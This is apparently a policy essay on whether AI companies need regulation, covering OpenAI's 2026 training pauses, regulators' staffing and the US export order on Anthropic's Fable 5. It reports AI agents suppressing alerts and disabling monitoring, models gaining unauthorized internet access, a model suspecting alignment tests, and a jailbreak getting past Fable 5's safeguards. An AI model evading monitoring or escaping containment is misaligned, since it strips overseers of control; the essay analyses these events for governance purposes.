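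But staff pressure has limits. Resigning draws attention, but it also removes a cautious person from the company, and those who stay may object less. Employees also advise on decisions that others make. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of experts recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendations. A board committee oversees those decisions, but outsiders learn little about a disagreement unless someone leaks it or leaves.

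### Whether companies keep their promises

Voluntary commitments are supposed to close the gap by putting a company's reputation at stake. Starting in July 2023, 16 companies made eight promises to the Biden White House, including to let outsiders test their models for weaknesses and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed scoring scheme based on the eight promises to grade each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over 50 percent. The average score for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

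A company that scored zero in that study may still have had excellent security and told nobody about it, because the details would help thieves. But a company risks very little of its reputation on a promise if nobody can see whether the promise is kept. Jennifer Wang and colleagues therefore recommended that companies disclose how they meet their commitments, in a form that others can verify.

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, another group of 16 companies, partly overlapping with the first, promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework was to state what level of risk the company would consider intolerable and what it would do to stay below it. Just before the Paris summit, OpenAI reported its own progress in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) and said it remained committed to its promises. *Evaluating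 AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside assessment by Stelling, Murray, Campos and Papadatos, graded the 12 frameworks that companies had published against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries.

The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company could reach 52 percent by adopting the best practices in its rivals' frameworks, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores. Most of the frameworks set no numerical limit on acceptable risk and did not specify which model capabilities would make the company stop development. Limits of this kind were a central part of what the Seoul signatories had promised. The study graded the quality of the written plans, though, and a company with a vague plan may behave better than its plan requires.

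Both studies date from 2025, and some of what they graded is no longer purely voluntary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the definitions of catastrophic and systemic risk in California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. A company that follows such a document today may be keeping a promise, obeying a law or both, so it is harder to attribute its behavior to self-restraint alone.

### OpenAI's pauses

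The best reply to the claim that AI companies are unchecked is that OpenAI held back its own work several times in August and September 2026, though no law required it to.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI held back | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Slowed its coming model, Astra | Tests that could not rule out "critical" hacking ability |
| August 18 (announced) | Two weeks of some training for its newest models, and its largest training run | The attack on Hugging Face, disclosed in July |
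| September 20 to October 1 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gaining limited access to the internet |
| September 28 (announced) | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns about unauthorized behavior |

These decisions were costly. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that the system introduced in August adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers, and that OpenAI said it would not bill customers for this. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that Altman said the shift toward safety would be costly but worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies. The simple company in the worked example would not have done this. Evidently, either OpenAI has more at stake than that company, or its leaders and staff care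 about more than money.

The August changes also addressed the kind of mistake OpenAI's staff made in June, when they let work continue despite being unsure about an alert. Monitoring tools now warn the safety teams within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run, a precaution that a regulator might also have chosen.

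But both training pauses came after something had gone wrong, so they are weaker evidence that companies take enough care in advance. An incident can make a company pause without changing how much of the harm it would bear. Suppose the company with $5 billion at stake had assumed that testing would cut the chance of disaster by 1.5 percentage points, then learns from an accident that the figure is 6. Its gain from the test rises to $300 million, just enough to cover the cost. The public would want the test at just 0.6 points, because 0.6 percent of $50 billion is also $300 million. Between 0.6 and 6 points, the company keeps training when the public would want it to stop. OpenAI's behavior in the summer of 2026 fits this pattern, since the first training pause came more than two months after the first warnings.

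The September pause also casts doubt on how much the August one achieved. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that it was the second in three months. According to Boone's account of the California complaint, OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The company tightened its controls again. By November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, its frontier training ran without live internet access, and a central system could halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. These precautions are substantial, but it took at least two containment failures to get all of them in place, and OpenAI alone decided when each set was good enough to resume.

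The slowdown of Astra and the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra are better evidence of foresight, because OpenAI acted on test results and staff concerns before any known accident with those models. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported the slowdown on August 7. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached its "Critical" threshold, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company prepared stronger safeguards and had released the model by September 11. Those few weeks may have been enough, but nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to decide whether they were.

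OpenAI's rivals did not have to join its August pause. A few days before OpenAI announced it, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report. Anthropic may have been right, since its models had not escaped a test environment in the same way. They had gained unauthorized access after staff mistakenly left them connected to the internet, Axios reported. But the disagreement shows why it is difficult to rely on each company's judgment. If Anthropic was wrong, OpenAI's pause did not reduce the danger from Anthropic's models, and OpenAI may have lost customers by pausing. Altman seemed to recognize this problem in September, when he discussed a joint pause with staff and told Fortune that companies had to put competition aside (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*).

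Despite its own restraint, OpenAI calls for public rules. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks for government interventions that "shift incentives" so that safety keeps pace with what models can do. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documents "should be required" before a frontier training run of the relevant kind continues. A large company can have selfish reasons to want rules, particularly ones that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. Still, OpenAI's two pauses are hard to cite as proof that its incentives don't need changing when the company itself says they do.

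In November, OpenAI also announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other research organizations would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. This could narrow the information gap more than another published promise would. But OpenAI chose the assessors, and a rival could decline to have any.

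### Where the checks are weakest

AI companies are checked, but unevenly. The checks work best when a paying customer suffers a visible harm that the company can afford to compensate, because the customer can complain, leave and sue. Even then they often come late, and the chatbot cases show how much a family may lose before a lawsuit begins. The checks are weaker when the victim is an outsider, as Hugging Face was, and they depend heavily on whether anyone can identify the company responsible. They are weakest for a disaster larger than the company could ever pay for, because insurers usually exclude it, customers cannot foresee it, and a lawsuit would come after the company had run out of money. The main remaining checks are the conscience and self-interest of the people in charge and the willingness of their staff to object.

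Premise 2 is therefore true of some harms and doubtful for others. It supports rules about containment, reporting and catastrophic risk well, because a company's interests there are poorly aligned with the public's. It gives less support to a general law covering every fault in every AI product, since customers and courts can already deal with many of those faults. The gap between a company's interests and the public's also varies between companies and over time. A company that has just had a public accident may be more careful for a while than any rule would make it.

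## The objection that regulators lack technical capacity

Government may be unable to do better even where companies take too little care. The main objection to premise 4 is that officials do not understand frontier models well enough to write or apply sensible rules.

In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues that legislatures and agencies cannot collect the knowledge that detailed rules require, because it is scattered among many people and keeps changing. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument against central planning. Dickinson argues that regulators of a fast-moving technology therefore have to guess where it is heading and fix their answers in law "before the questions have even stabilized". They also struggle to correct wrong guesses, because procedural requirements, legal risk and politics have made American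 rulemaking slow, a condition known as ossification. Dickinson would rather leave most new problems to the general law of negligence, fraud and contract, which judges can adapt one case at a time.

Technical capacity means the staff, access, tools and time that a regulator needs to judge an AI system for itself. The objection therefore combines four claims:

- Staff: governments cannot hire and keep enough people who understand frontier models.
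- Access: officials cannot see what the companies see.
- Measurement: nobody has a reliable test for some of the properties that rules name.
- Speed: AI changes faster than the law.

These claims need separate answers. Funding can ease staff shortages, and a legal power to demand records can improve access to information. But more funding does not guarantee that anyone will develop the tests that are still missing, and hiring engineers does not make a legislature work faster.

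### Staff and money

The shortage is plain in the United States. Congress provided $10 million in fiscal 2024 to set up CAISI's predecessor but cut the overall budget of its parent, NIST, by more than 10 percent, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025). CAISI's funding for fiscal 2026 was still up to $10 million. Britain spends about eight times as much on its counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

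The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's working budget at about $15 million, including part of a loan from a federal technology fund. It estimates that the center needs at least $84 million a year to do all the AI readiness work assigned to it in the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* cited the same two figures in July 2026. The institute estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for 43 people and $84 million for 240, if the center bought no computing power and hired no contractors.

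The $84 million differs from what a regulator would cost, though, because it includes work that no rule on American developers would require, such as tracking foreign competitors and shaping international standards, and leaves out the inspectors and lawyers that an enforcement agency would need. The Institute for Progress also estimated that a smaller CAISI, able to run basic tests for the most serious risks, would cost $26 million. The administration has asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027. The institute also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it matched Britain's share of government spending, but that figure is a poor measure of need because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

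Lawmakers know the budget is low. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House science committee unanimously approved a bill in June 2026 to authorize $20 million a year for CAISI. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient". He offered one amendment to raise it to $100 million and another to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the center could hire, then withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. An authorization only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money separately.

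Government pay makes it harder to hire technical staff. The Institute for Progress based its estimate on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, and said that senior researchers would need more. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, reported that the European Commission was advertising jobs at $55,000 to $120,000, with tax advantages, while technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn seven figures. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute told Axios that less than 1 percent of people with AI doctorates go into government.

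Besides low pay, slow hiring and nationality requirements also make recruitment difficult. According to Transformer, hiring at the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Staff had to be EU citizens, and the office was under pressure to balance nationalities. At the time, its safety unit still had no head.

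CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. ABC News reported that the center hired and fired a director within days in April 2026, and that the next one resigned after a few months. NIST's head now also runs the center. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. More funding would not resolve a dispute over who is in charge.

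In Europe the legal powers are much stronger, but the team is small. When the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, the unit responsible had 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In a reply to a member of the European Parliament, the Commission gave a slightly higher figure of over 40 people in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, in an office of more than 140 (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The office has grown since late 2024, when Voss, a German member of the Parliament, counted about 85 people there, some 30 of them working on the AI Act. Eight think tanks have since asked for the 36-person team to grow to 160 by 2030, according to the Czech news brief *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026). AI Founders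 expects enforcement to depend mostly on complaints until then.

Thirty-six people is about seven for each of the roughly five frontier labs. That could be enough to read safety frameworks and question the companies about them, but it is a small staff for testing every new model, especially when one developer releases several in a few weeks.

Britain has spread responsibility for AI among at least 13 existing regulators. Three of them told a parliamentary committee in February 2026 that the law on discrimination and rights was largely adequate but that they lacked the resources to enforce it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Mary-Ann Stephenson, chair of the Equality and Human Rights Commission, said its budget had stood at £17.1 million since 2012, equivalent to a 35 percent cut. That 14-year freeze is good evidence that the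 commission's complaint is justified, even though agencies usually ask for more money.

Britain also has the best counterexample to the claim that governments cannot hire technical experts. UK AISI had about 250 staff in August 2025, around 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. Its recruits included Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Within three months of its founding in 2023, it had hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience at frontier labs, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. It started with £100 million, pays more than most of the civil service, and hires people of nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. At least two people left the EU's AI Office for UK AISI in 2025.

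| Body | Size | Power to make a developer cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million a year, plus part of a loan | None |
| UK AISI | About 250 staff in August 2025; a budget roughly eight times CAISI's | None; it tests by agreement |
| Safety unit of the EU's AI Office | 36 to just over 40 staff | Can demand documents and access to models; the Commission can fine |

Most regulators today lack technical staff, but a government can recruit experts if it is willing to bend its usual rules on pay and hiring, as the UK did for UK AISI.

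### What officials cannot see

Anyone can question a public chatbot, and a skilled tester can learn a lot that way. But some of the most important evidence never leaves the company, including internal test results, logs of what agents did during training, the version of a model without its safeguards, and models used only in-house, like the main one in the attack on Hugging Face.

Outsiders struggle to establish even basic facts about AI models. In *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) compared official AI policies in the EU, the United States and China with the tools available to carry them out. They found few ways to discover what was in a model's training data without access to its inner workings. They also found no way to verify whether somebody was training a large model, though EU and US rules required developers to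 report such models. Researchers had proposed computer chips that count or limit their own calculations, but regulators could not yet rely on them.

Governments have repeatedly learned of important events late. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend American power grids and hospitals, still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model weeks after its release, according to the Institute for Progress. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai, 2026).

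A company that cooperates with a regulator can still choose what to show. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief by von Knebel for the Canadian research institute Mila, describes how regulated firms can swamp an agency with complex material or hand over only the evidence that suits them. An agency without its own experts may not notice either tactic, so it ends up depending on the companies it is supposed to check.

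The best answer to the access problem is a legal power to demand information, like the one the EU gained on August 2, 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on August 24. 高 reported that the Commission has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which could bring in evidence that no company would volunteer.

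Three weeks is quick for a new power, which suggests that a small team can use one. But a right to documents helps only officials who know what to ask for. Someone who has worked in a lab would know that agent logs exist, roughly what they contain, and how a summary might mislead. Access is therefore the easiest of the four gaps to close by law, as long as the agency has at least a few such people.

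### Whether anyone can test for what a rule names

A rule often names a property, such as dangerous hacking ability, unfairness or a tendency to deceive. If nobody can measure the property, the rule is hard to enforce however many engineers the agency employs.

Reuel and colleagues found many such cases in 2024. The AI Act calls for data with "appropriate statistical properties" and attention to bias, but researchers had no generally accepted way to turn fairness into a technical requirement. Several governments wanted companies to test for a wide range of risks, many of which had no test. Experts were also unsure how well existing tests measured what they were meant to.

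A model's abilities are the easiest to test. If a model breaks into a test network, it can hack at least that well. A failure proves less, because performance depends heavily on the tools and instructions the model receives. In a careful evaluation, according to the Institute for Progress, testers try different set-ups to draw out the model's best work, then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether it failed for lack of skill or because the question was faulty.

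Good behavior is much harder to test, since a model may act differently when it suspects it is being watched. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, UK AISI reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of its conduct, in 96 percent of cases. Its behavior in such tests may therefore reveal little about how it usually behaves.

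That result leaves less usable evidence, though it does not show that the model was hiding anything. Suppose testers run 1,000 trials and see no misconduct. If all the trials are informative, the testers can rule out a misconduct rate above about 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. But if the model raised the possibility of a test in 960 trials and only the other 40 count, they can rule out only a rate above about 7 percent. Even those 40 may be unreliable, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

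Defenders of regulation reply that the companies have the same difficulty. OpenAI slowed its Astra model in August 2026 because its tests could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability. If a developer cannot measure a danger, its assurance that a model is safe deserves no more trust than an official's warning.

This is a good answer to the claim that companies should decide alone, but it doesn't justify a badly designed rule. A company can act on a hunch without explaining itself, but a regulator that blocks a product has to justify the decision, perhaps in court, and treat the next company the same way. Without an agreed measure, its decisions will look arbitrary. The government's decision to put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026 looked arbitrary to some people. Axios reported that the government and industry had no shared standard for how serious a jailbreak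 must be to cause alarm.

The measurement claim is therefore strongest against rules about a model's intentions or fairness. It is weaker against rules about hacking, where tests have improved a great deal since 2024, and it hardly affects requirements to keep logs or report break-ins.

### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. *Regulating for the future*, from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, attributes the problem partly to a "set and forget" habit, in which governments write a rule for one technology and rarely check how it is working. In February 2026, Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the British communications regulator, told the parliamentary committee that regulation could not keep up with AI, Computer Weekly reported.

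The AI Act is a fair example. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. They gave the Act final approval in May 2024, more than two years before the Commission could enforce those rules.

Acting earlier also has a drawback, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. When a technology is new, people accept rules for it fairly easily but cannot tell what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, companies and customers depend on the technology and resist change. The OECD calls this the Collingridge dilemma. The dilemma has eased for some AI risks, because the incidents of 2026 provided evidence about escaping agents while many politicians were still eager to act. It remains acute for catastrophic risks, because clear evidence might come only from the disaster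 itself.

Figures from METR give a sense of the speed. In November 2026 it reported that the length of task that AI can handle was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person and counts the length at which a model succeeds half the time. If that pace held, the growth over 12 and 24 months would be:

2^(12 / 3.6) ≈ 10

2^(24 / 3.6) ≈ 100

The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. If that length grows about tenfold a year, a law that takes effect 12 months after it passes would first apply to models that manage tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. With a 24-month delay, the figure would be about 2,700 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work.

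The trend may not last, METR's tasks are largely about software, and a model that can work 10 times longer is not necessarily 10 times more dangerous. Still, a legal definition of "advanced" models written today will probably describe ordinary ones by the time the law applies.

Tests can go out of date as quickly as laws. The Institute for Progress says evaluations can run for many years before they need major updates, and its cost estimate relies partly on that. UK AISI's experience with hacking tests suggests otherwise. No model had beaten even its small, weakly defended test network until April 2026, but by December two OpenAI models were beating its hardest one. An agency that tests hacking will have to keep building new tests, so $84 million may be too little for that part of the work.

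Rapid change in AI does less damage to rules that do not depend on what models can do. A 72-hour deadline for reporting a break-in will make as much sense in 2028 as it does now. Legislators can also put a general duty in the statute and let an agency revise the tests and thresholds, but the agency's own procedures may be slow, as Dickinson's point about ossification suggests. Some designs avoid this difficulty by requiring less technical knowledge of the regulator.

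Dickinson prefers general law, which holds up over time as well as a statutory duty of care does, but courts are slow. The California case over lead paint took 19 years. General law also moves the knowledge problem to the courts, because a judge in a case about a frontier model needs expert help just as an agency does. The judge does have the advantage of hearing the case after everyone knows what went wrong.

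Regulators could also use AI to work faster. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier* recommends that agencies hire engineers to work with their lawyers and let AI agents do a first check of licence and permit applications. John Nay and Troy Paredes, who wrote it in 2025, both work for an AI company, Norm Ai, and their main aim is to remove rules that get in the way of AI. Using AI is still sensible for paperwork, but it is riskier for judging frontier models, because an agency might have to rely on a tool made by the company under review.

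### How accurate a regulator has to be

A regulator can make some mistakes and still do more good than harm. To estimate how many, we can extend the earlier example, in which a $300 million delay for testing prevented $750 million of expected harm. Delaying that risky release makes the public $450 million better off, while delaying a safe release costs $300 million and prevents no harm.

Now suppose that one release in ten is risky, and that the company would skip the test unless someone made it wait. A regulator delays 80 percent of risky releases and, by mistake, 10 percent of safe ones. For every ten releases the average result is:

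- gain from the one risky release: 0.8 × $450 million = $360 million
- loss from the nine safe releases: 9 × 0.1 × $300 million = $270 million
- net gain: $90 million

If the regulator instead delays 20 percent of safe releases, the loss doubles to $540 million, and the public ends up $180 million worse off than with no regulator. The regulator catches as many dangerous models as before, but safe releases are so much more common that even a modest rate of false alarms outweighs the benefit.

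With these figures, a regulator has to be more than six times as likely to delay a risky release as a safe one. An agency that cannot tell the two apart will fall short of that ratio, however strict or lenient it is.

| Regulator | Risky releases delayed | Safe releases delayed | Net result per ten releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly accurate | 80% | 10% | Gain of $90 million |
| More false alarms | 80% | 20% | Loss of $180 million |
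| Fairly accurate but twice as slow | 80% | 10% | Loss of $420 million |
| Delays everything | 100% | 100% | Loss of $2.25 billion |

The slow regulator in the table makes the same judgments as the accurate one, but each delay costs $600 million instead of $300 million. Understaffing can therefore make a useful agency harmful by slowing its decisions, even if the agency makes no more mistakes.

All of these numbers are invented, and different ones can reverse the result. If three releases in ten were risky, even the regulator with more false alarms would produce a net gain of $660 million. If the disaster would cost more than $200 billion instead of $50 billion, delaying every release would be worthwhile, and the regulator's accuracy would hardly matter. Part of the disagreement over capacity comes from such differences in estimates. Someone who fears a catastrophe can accept a clumsy regulator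 that someone who expects ordinary product faults would reject, and both may be reasoning correctly from their own estimates.

The calculation also applies only to a power to delay. If a reporting rule produces a false alarm, an engineer spends a few days writing, so a regulator with modest skills can run such a rule without doing much damage.

### Whether capacity follows the mandate

Supporters of regulation often reply that an agency becomes competent once it has money and legal powers, so present weakness is no reason to withhold them. UK AISI is their best evidence that money builds competence. On December 1, 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had hardened the network and had not planted a way in. It concluded that the result supported OpenAI's "Critical"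 rating for both models' hacking ability.

UK AISI, a public body, built a demanding test, ran it on two of the most capable models in the world with their safeguards off, and checked a company's claim about its own product. This is close to what a regulator of frontier models would have to do. Nobody was actively defending the test network, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. UK AISI reported these flaws itself, which is also a sign of competence.

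It has never had to act as a regulator, though. It doesn't decide whether a model may go on sale or defend those decisions in court. It depends on developers' cooperation, which the Trump administration briefly told American companies to withhold, and companies might be less open with testers who could stop a release.

Capacity has not consistently followed legal powers either. Britain built the strongest team of the three without giving it any power over developers. The EU gave strong powers to a much smaller unit. The United States kept adding to CAISI's duties while keeping its appropriation at $10 million. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* found that nearly two fifths of the AI Action Plan's recommendations involve the Commerce Department and warned of "immense institutional challenges" in carrying them out. A mandate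 can justify a larger budget, but legislators still have to approve one.

The history of older agencies supports the reply up to a point. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than 100 Americans, Congress required drug makers to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that new drugs were safe. In 1962 it also required them to prove that the drugs worked. The FDA did not have the staff to review the thousands of drugs already on sale, so it brought in panels from the National Academy of Sciences. Congress gave the Commerce Department power to certify aircraft in 1926, when the government had little experience of doing so. Expert agencies might never have developed if legislators had waited for them before passing these laws.

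But drugs and aircraft are easier to regulate in some ways. A pill stays the same after approval, while an AI model's behavior can change with new tools or instructions. Clinical trials give drug companies and regulators a common method for judging a drug, but no comparable method exists for some dangers of AI. Universities also trained many pharmacologists who had never worked for a drug company, while knowledge of frontier models is concentrated inside the firms that build them. The FDA had to review drugs for safety 24 years before it had to judge their effectiveness, and an AI regulator could expect far less time to develop.

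Agencies can also become too dependent on industry after they build expertise. Von Knebel points to the Federal Aviation Administration, which let Boeing do much of its own safety certification before two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. He also notes that drug companies' fees fund much of the FDA's reviews, and that approvals have become faster while safety withdrawals have increased. This does not prove that the fees caused the withdrawals.

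This history supports giving an AI agency duties before it is fully expert. It gives much less support to letting the agency block models from its first day, when its false alarms would do the most harm and nobody would know how often it was wrong. Congress could first require the agency to test models, record its predictions, and compare them with what happens after release. Disasters are rare, so that record would be incomplete, but it would show whether the agency could tell a risky model from a safe one, at least in areas where failures are common.

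## A test of capacity: the US order against Anthropic's Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced a frontier model off the market, with no such record to show how good its judgment was. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, called it the first time the government had explicitly limited a frontier model's release. The episode is the closest so far to a real test of premise 4, because officials had to judge a technical danger within about a day.

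### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with heavy safeguards against hacking, but gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to trusted organizations for defensive work. It had kept an earlier Mythos model from the public because that model was too good at finding software flaws, so the case for releasing Fable 5 depended on its safeguards.

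Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak. Amazon told Anthropic, and on June 11 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy first raised the jailbreak with the White House on a call about something else. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, heard instead that Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback. If so, officials were already looking for weaknesses.

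On June 12 officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. They held three calls with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. American export rules can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

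Anthropic's engineers flew to Washington that weekend, but by June 16 the talks had stalled. On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the controls on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 was available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a stronger filter. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

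### The officials' account and Anthropic's

Officials say they imposed the controls because Anthropic would not act itself. One told Fox Business that the company's response to the problem had led to the order (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that Amodei refused to cooperate and that the administration acted reluctantly, according to Fortune (2026). In a Politico report quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, other officials called the controls "a last resort" after hours of pleading. Fox Business, relaying the officials' case, also reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model.

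Anthropic disputes nearly all of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the letter did not explain the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. People close to the company deny that it refused to fix anything. Anthropic also says the government explicitly approved Fable's release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The company says it worked before the launch with the US government, UK AISI and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards.

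Anthropic's main defense is that the jailbreak produced nothing that weaker models could not. It led Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same demonstration.

The two sides were largely answering different questions. Officials asked whether anyone had got past the safeguards, and nobody disputes that Amazon had. Anthropic questioned whether what the safeguards blocked was dangerous, and some outside experts took its side. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, had seen Amazon's findings and thought the prompts supported defensive work. Nearly 150 security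 leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order. Not all of this opinion was independent, though, because Anthropic had enlisted an outside expert to assess the findings.

The officials also had a better argument than the word "recklessness" suggests. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* pointed out that Anthropic itself thought the model too dangerous for the public without safeguards. If those safeguards were easy to bypass, Fable 5 would carry much of the same danger. On June 12 nobody could rule out that a small hole in the safeguards would lead to a larger one.

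But the jailbreak does not explain the whole order. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design, so a flaw in Fable's safeguards was no reason to restrict it. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a second motive, the suspicion that a China-linked group had used Mythos. According to Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*, which summarizes the Washington Post, Anthropic showed officials a list of 111 organizations it planned to give access, then disclosed that about 50 others already had it. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration believed had ties to China. Anthropic cut that firm off, but the Post reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

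Export controls fit that worry much better than they fit a jailbreak, which an American criminal can use as easily as a foreign one.

### Whether technical staff examined the jailbreak first

Some probably did. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had run Amazon's findings past the NSA and felt it had "proof". The NSA has many people who understand hacking. Still, little more than a day passed between Jassy's call and the letter, and "run past" could mean anything from a laboratory test to a quick opinion by phone.

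The public evidence is weaker for CAISI. None of the officials who Cai and Haslett say were on the calls came from CAISI. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, S&P Global (2026) reported. When a member asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. That answer does not show whether CAISI had examined this jailbreak before June 12. Kessler also said that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order, because letters of this type do not require it.

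Anthropic says CAISI has tested both the old and the new safeguards and agrees that they are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI must have tested the new ones after the order, but Anthropic doesn't say when CAISI tested the old ones. If CAISI already held that view on June 12, either nobody asked for it or somebody overruled it. The Center for AI Safety reported that the June 2 executive order had spread testing among several security agencies instead of giving CAISI the central role. Officials then reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, which makes it harder for outsiders to find out what CAISI thought.

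### How serious a jailbreak has to be

Anthropic believes that no developer can make a model completely immune to jailbreaks, and Herrera and Nolan found many security experts who agree. If any jailbreak justified withdrawal, no frontier model could stay on sale, but if none did, a company could release a dangerous model with safeguards that barely worked. A sensible threshold lies in between, but in June neither the industry nor the government had agreed on one.

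The design of Fable's filters makes the threshold harder for outsiders to see. The filters deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless but resemble dangerous ones. A minor jailbreak gets some of these requests through without unlocking dangerous behavior. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behavior, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classed Amazon's jailbreak as minor, and said on June 30 that nobody had yet found a universal one for Fable 5.

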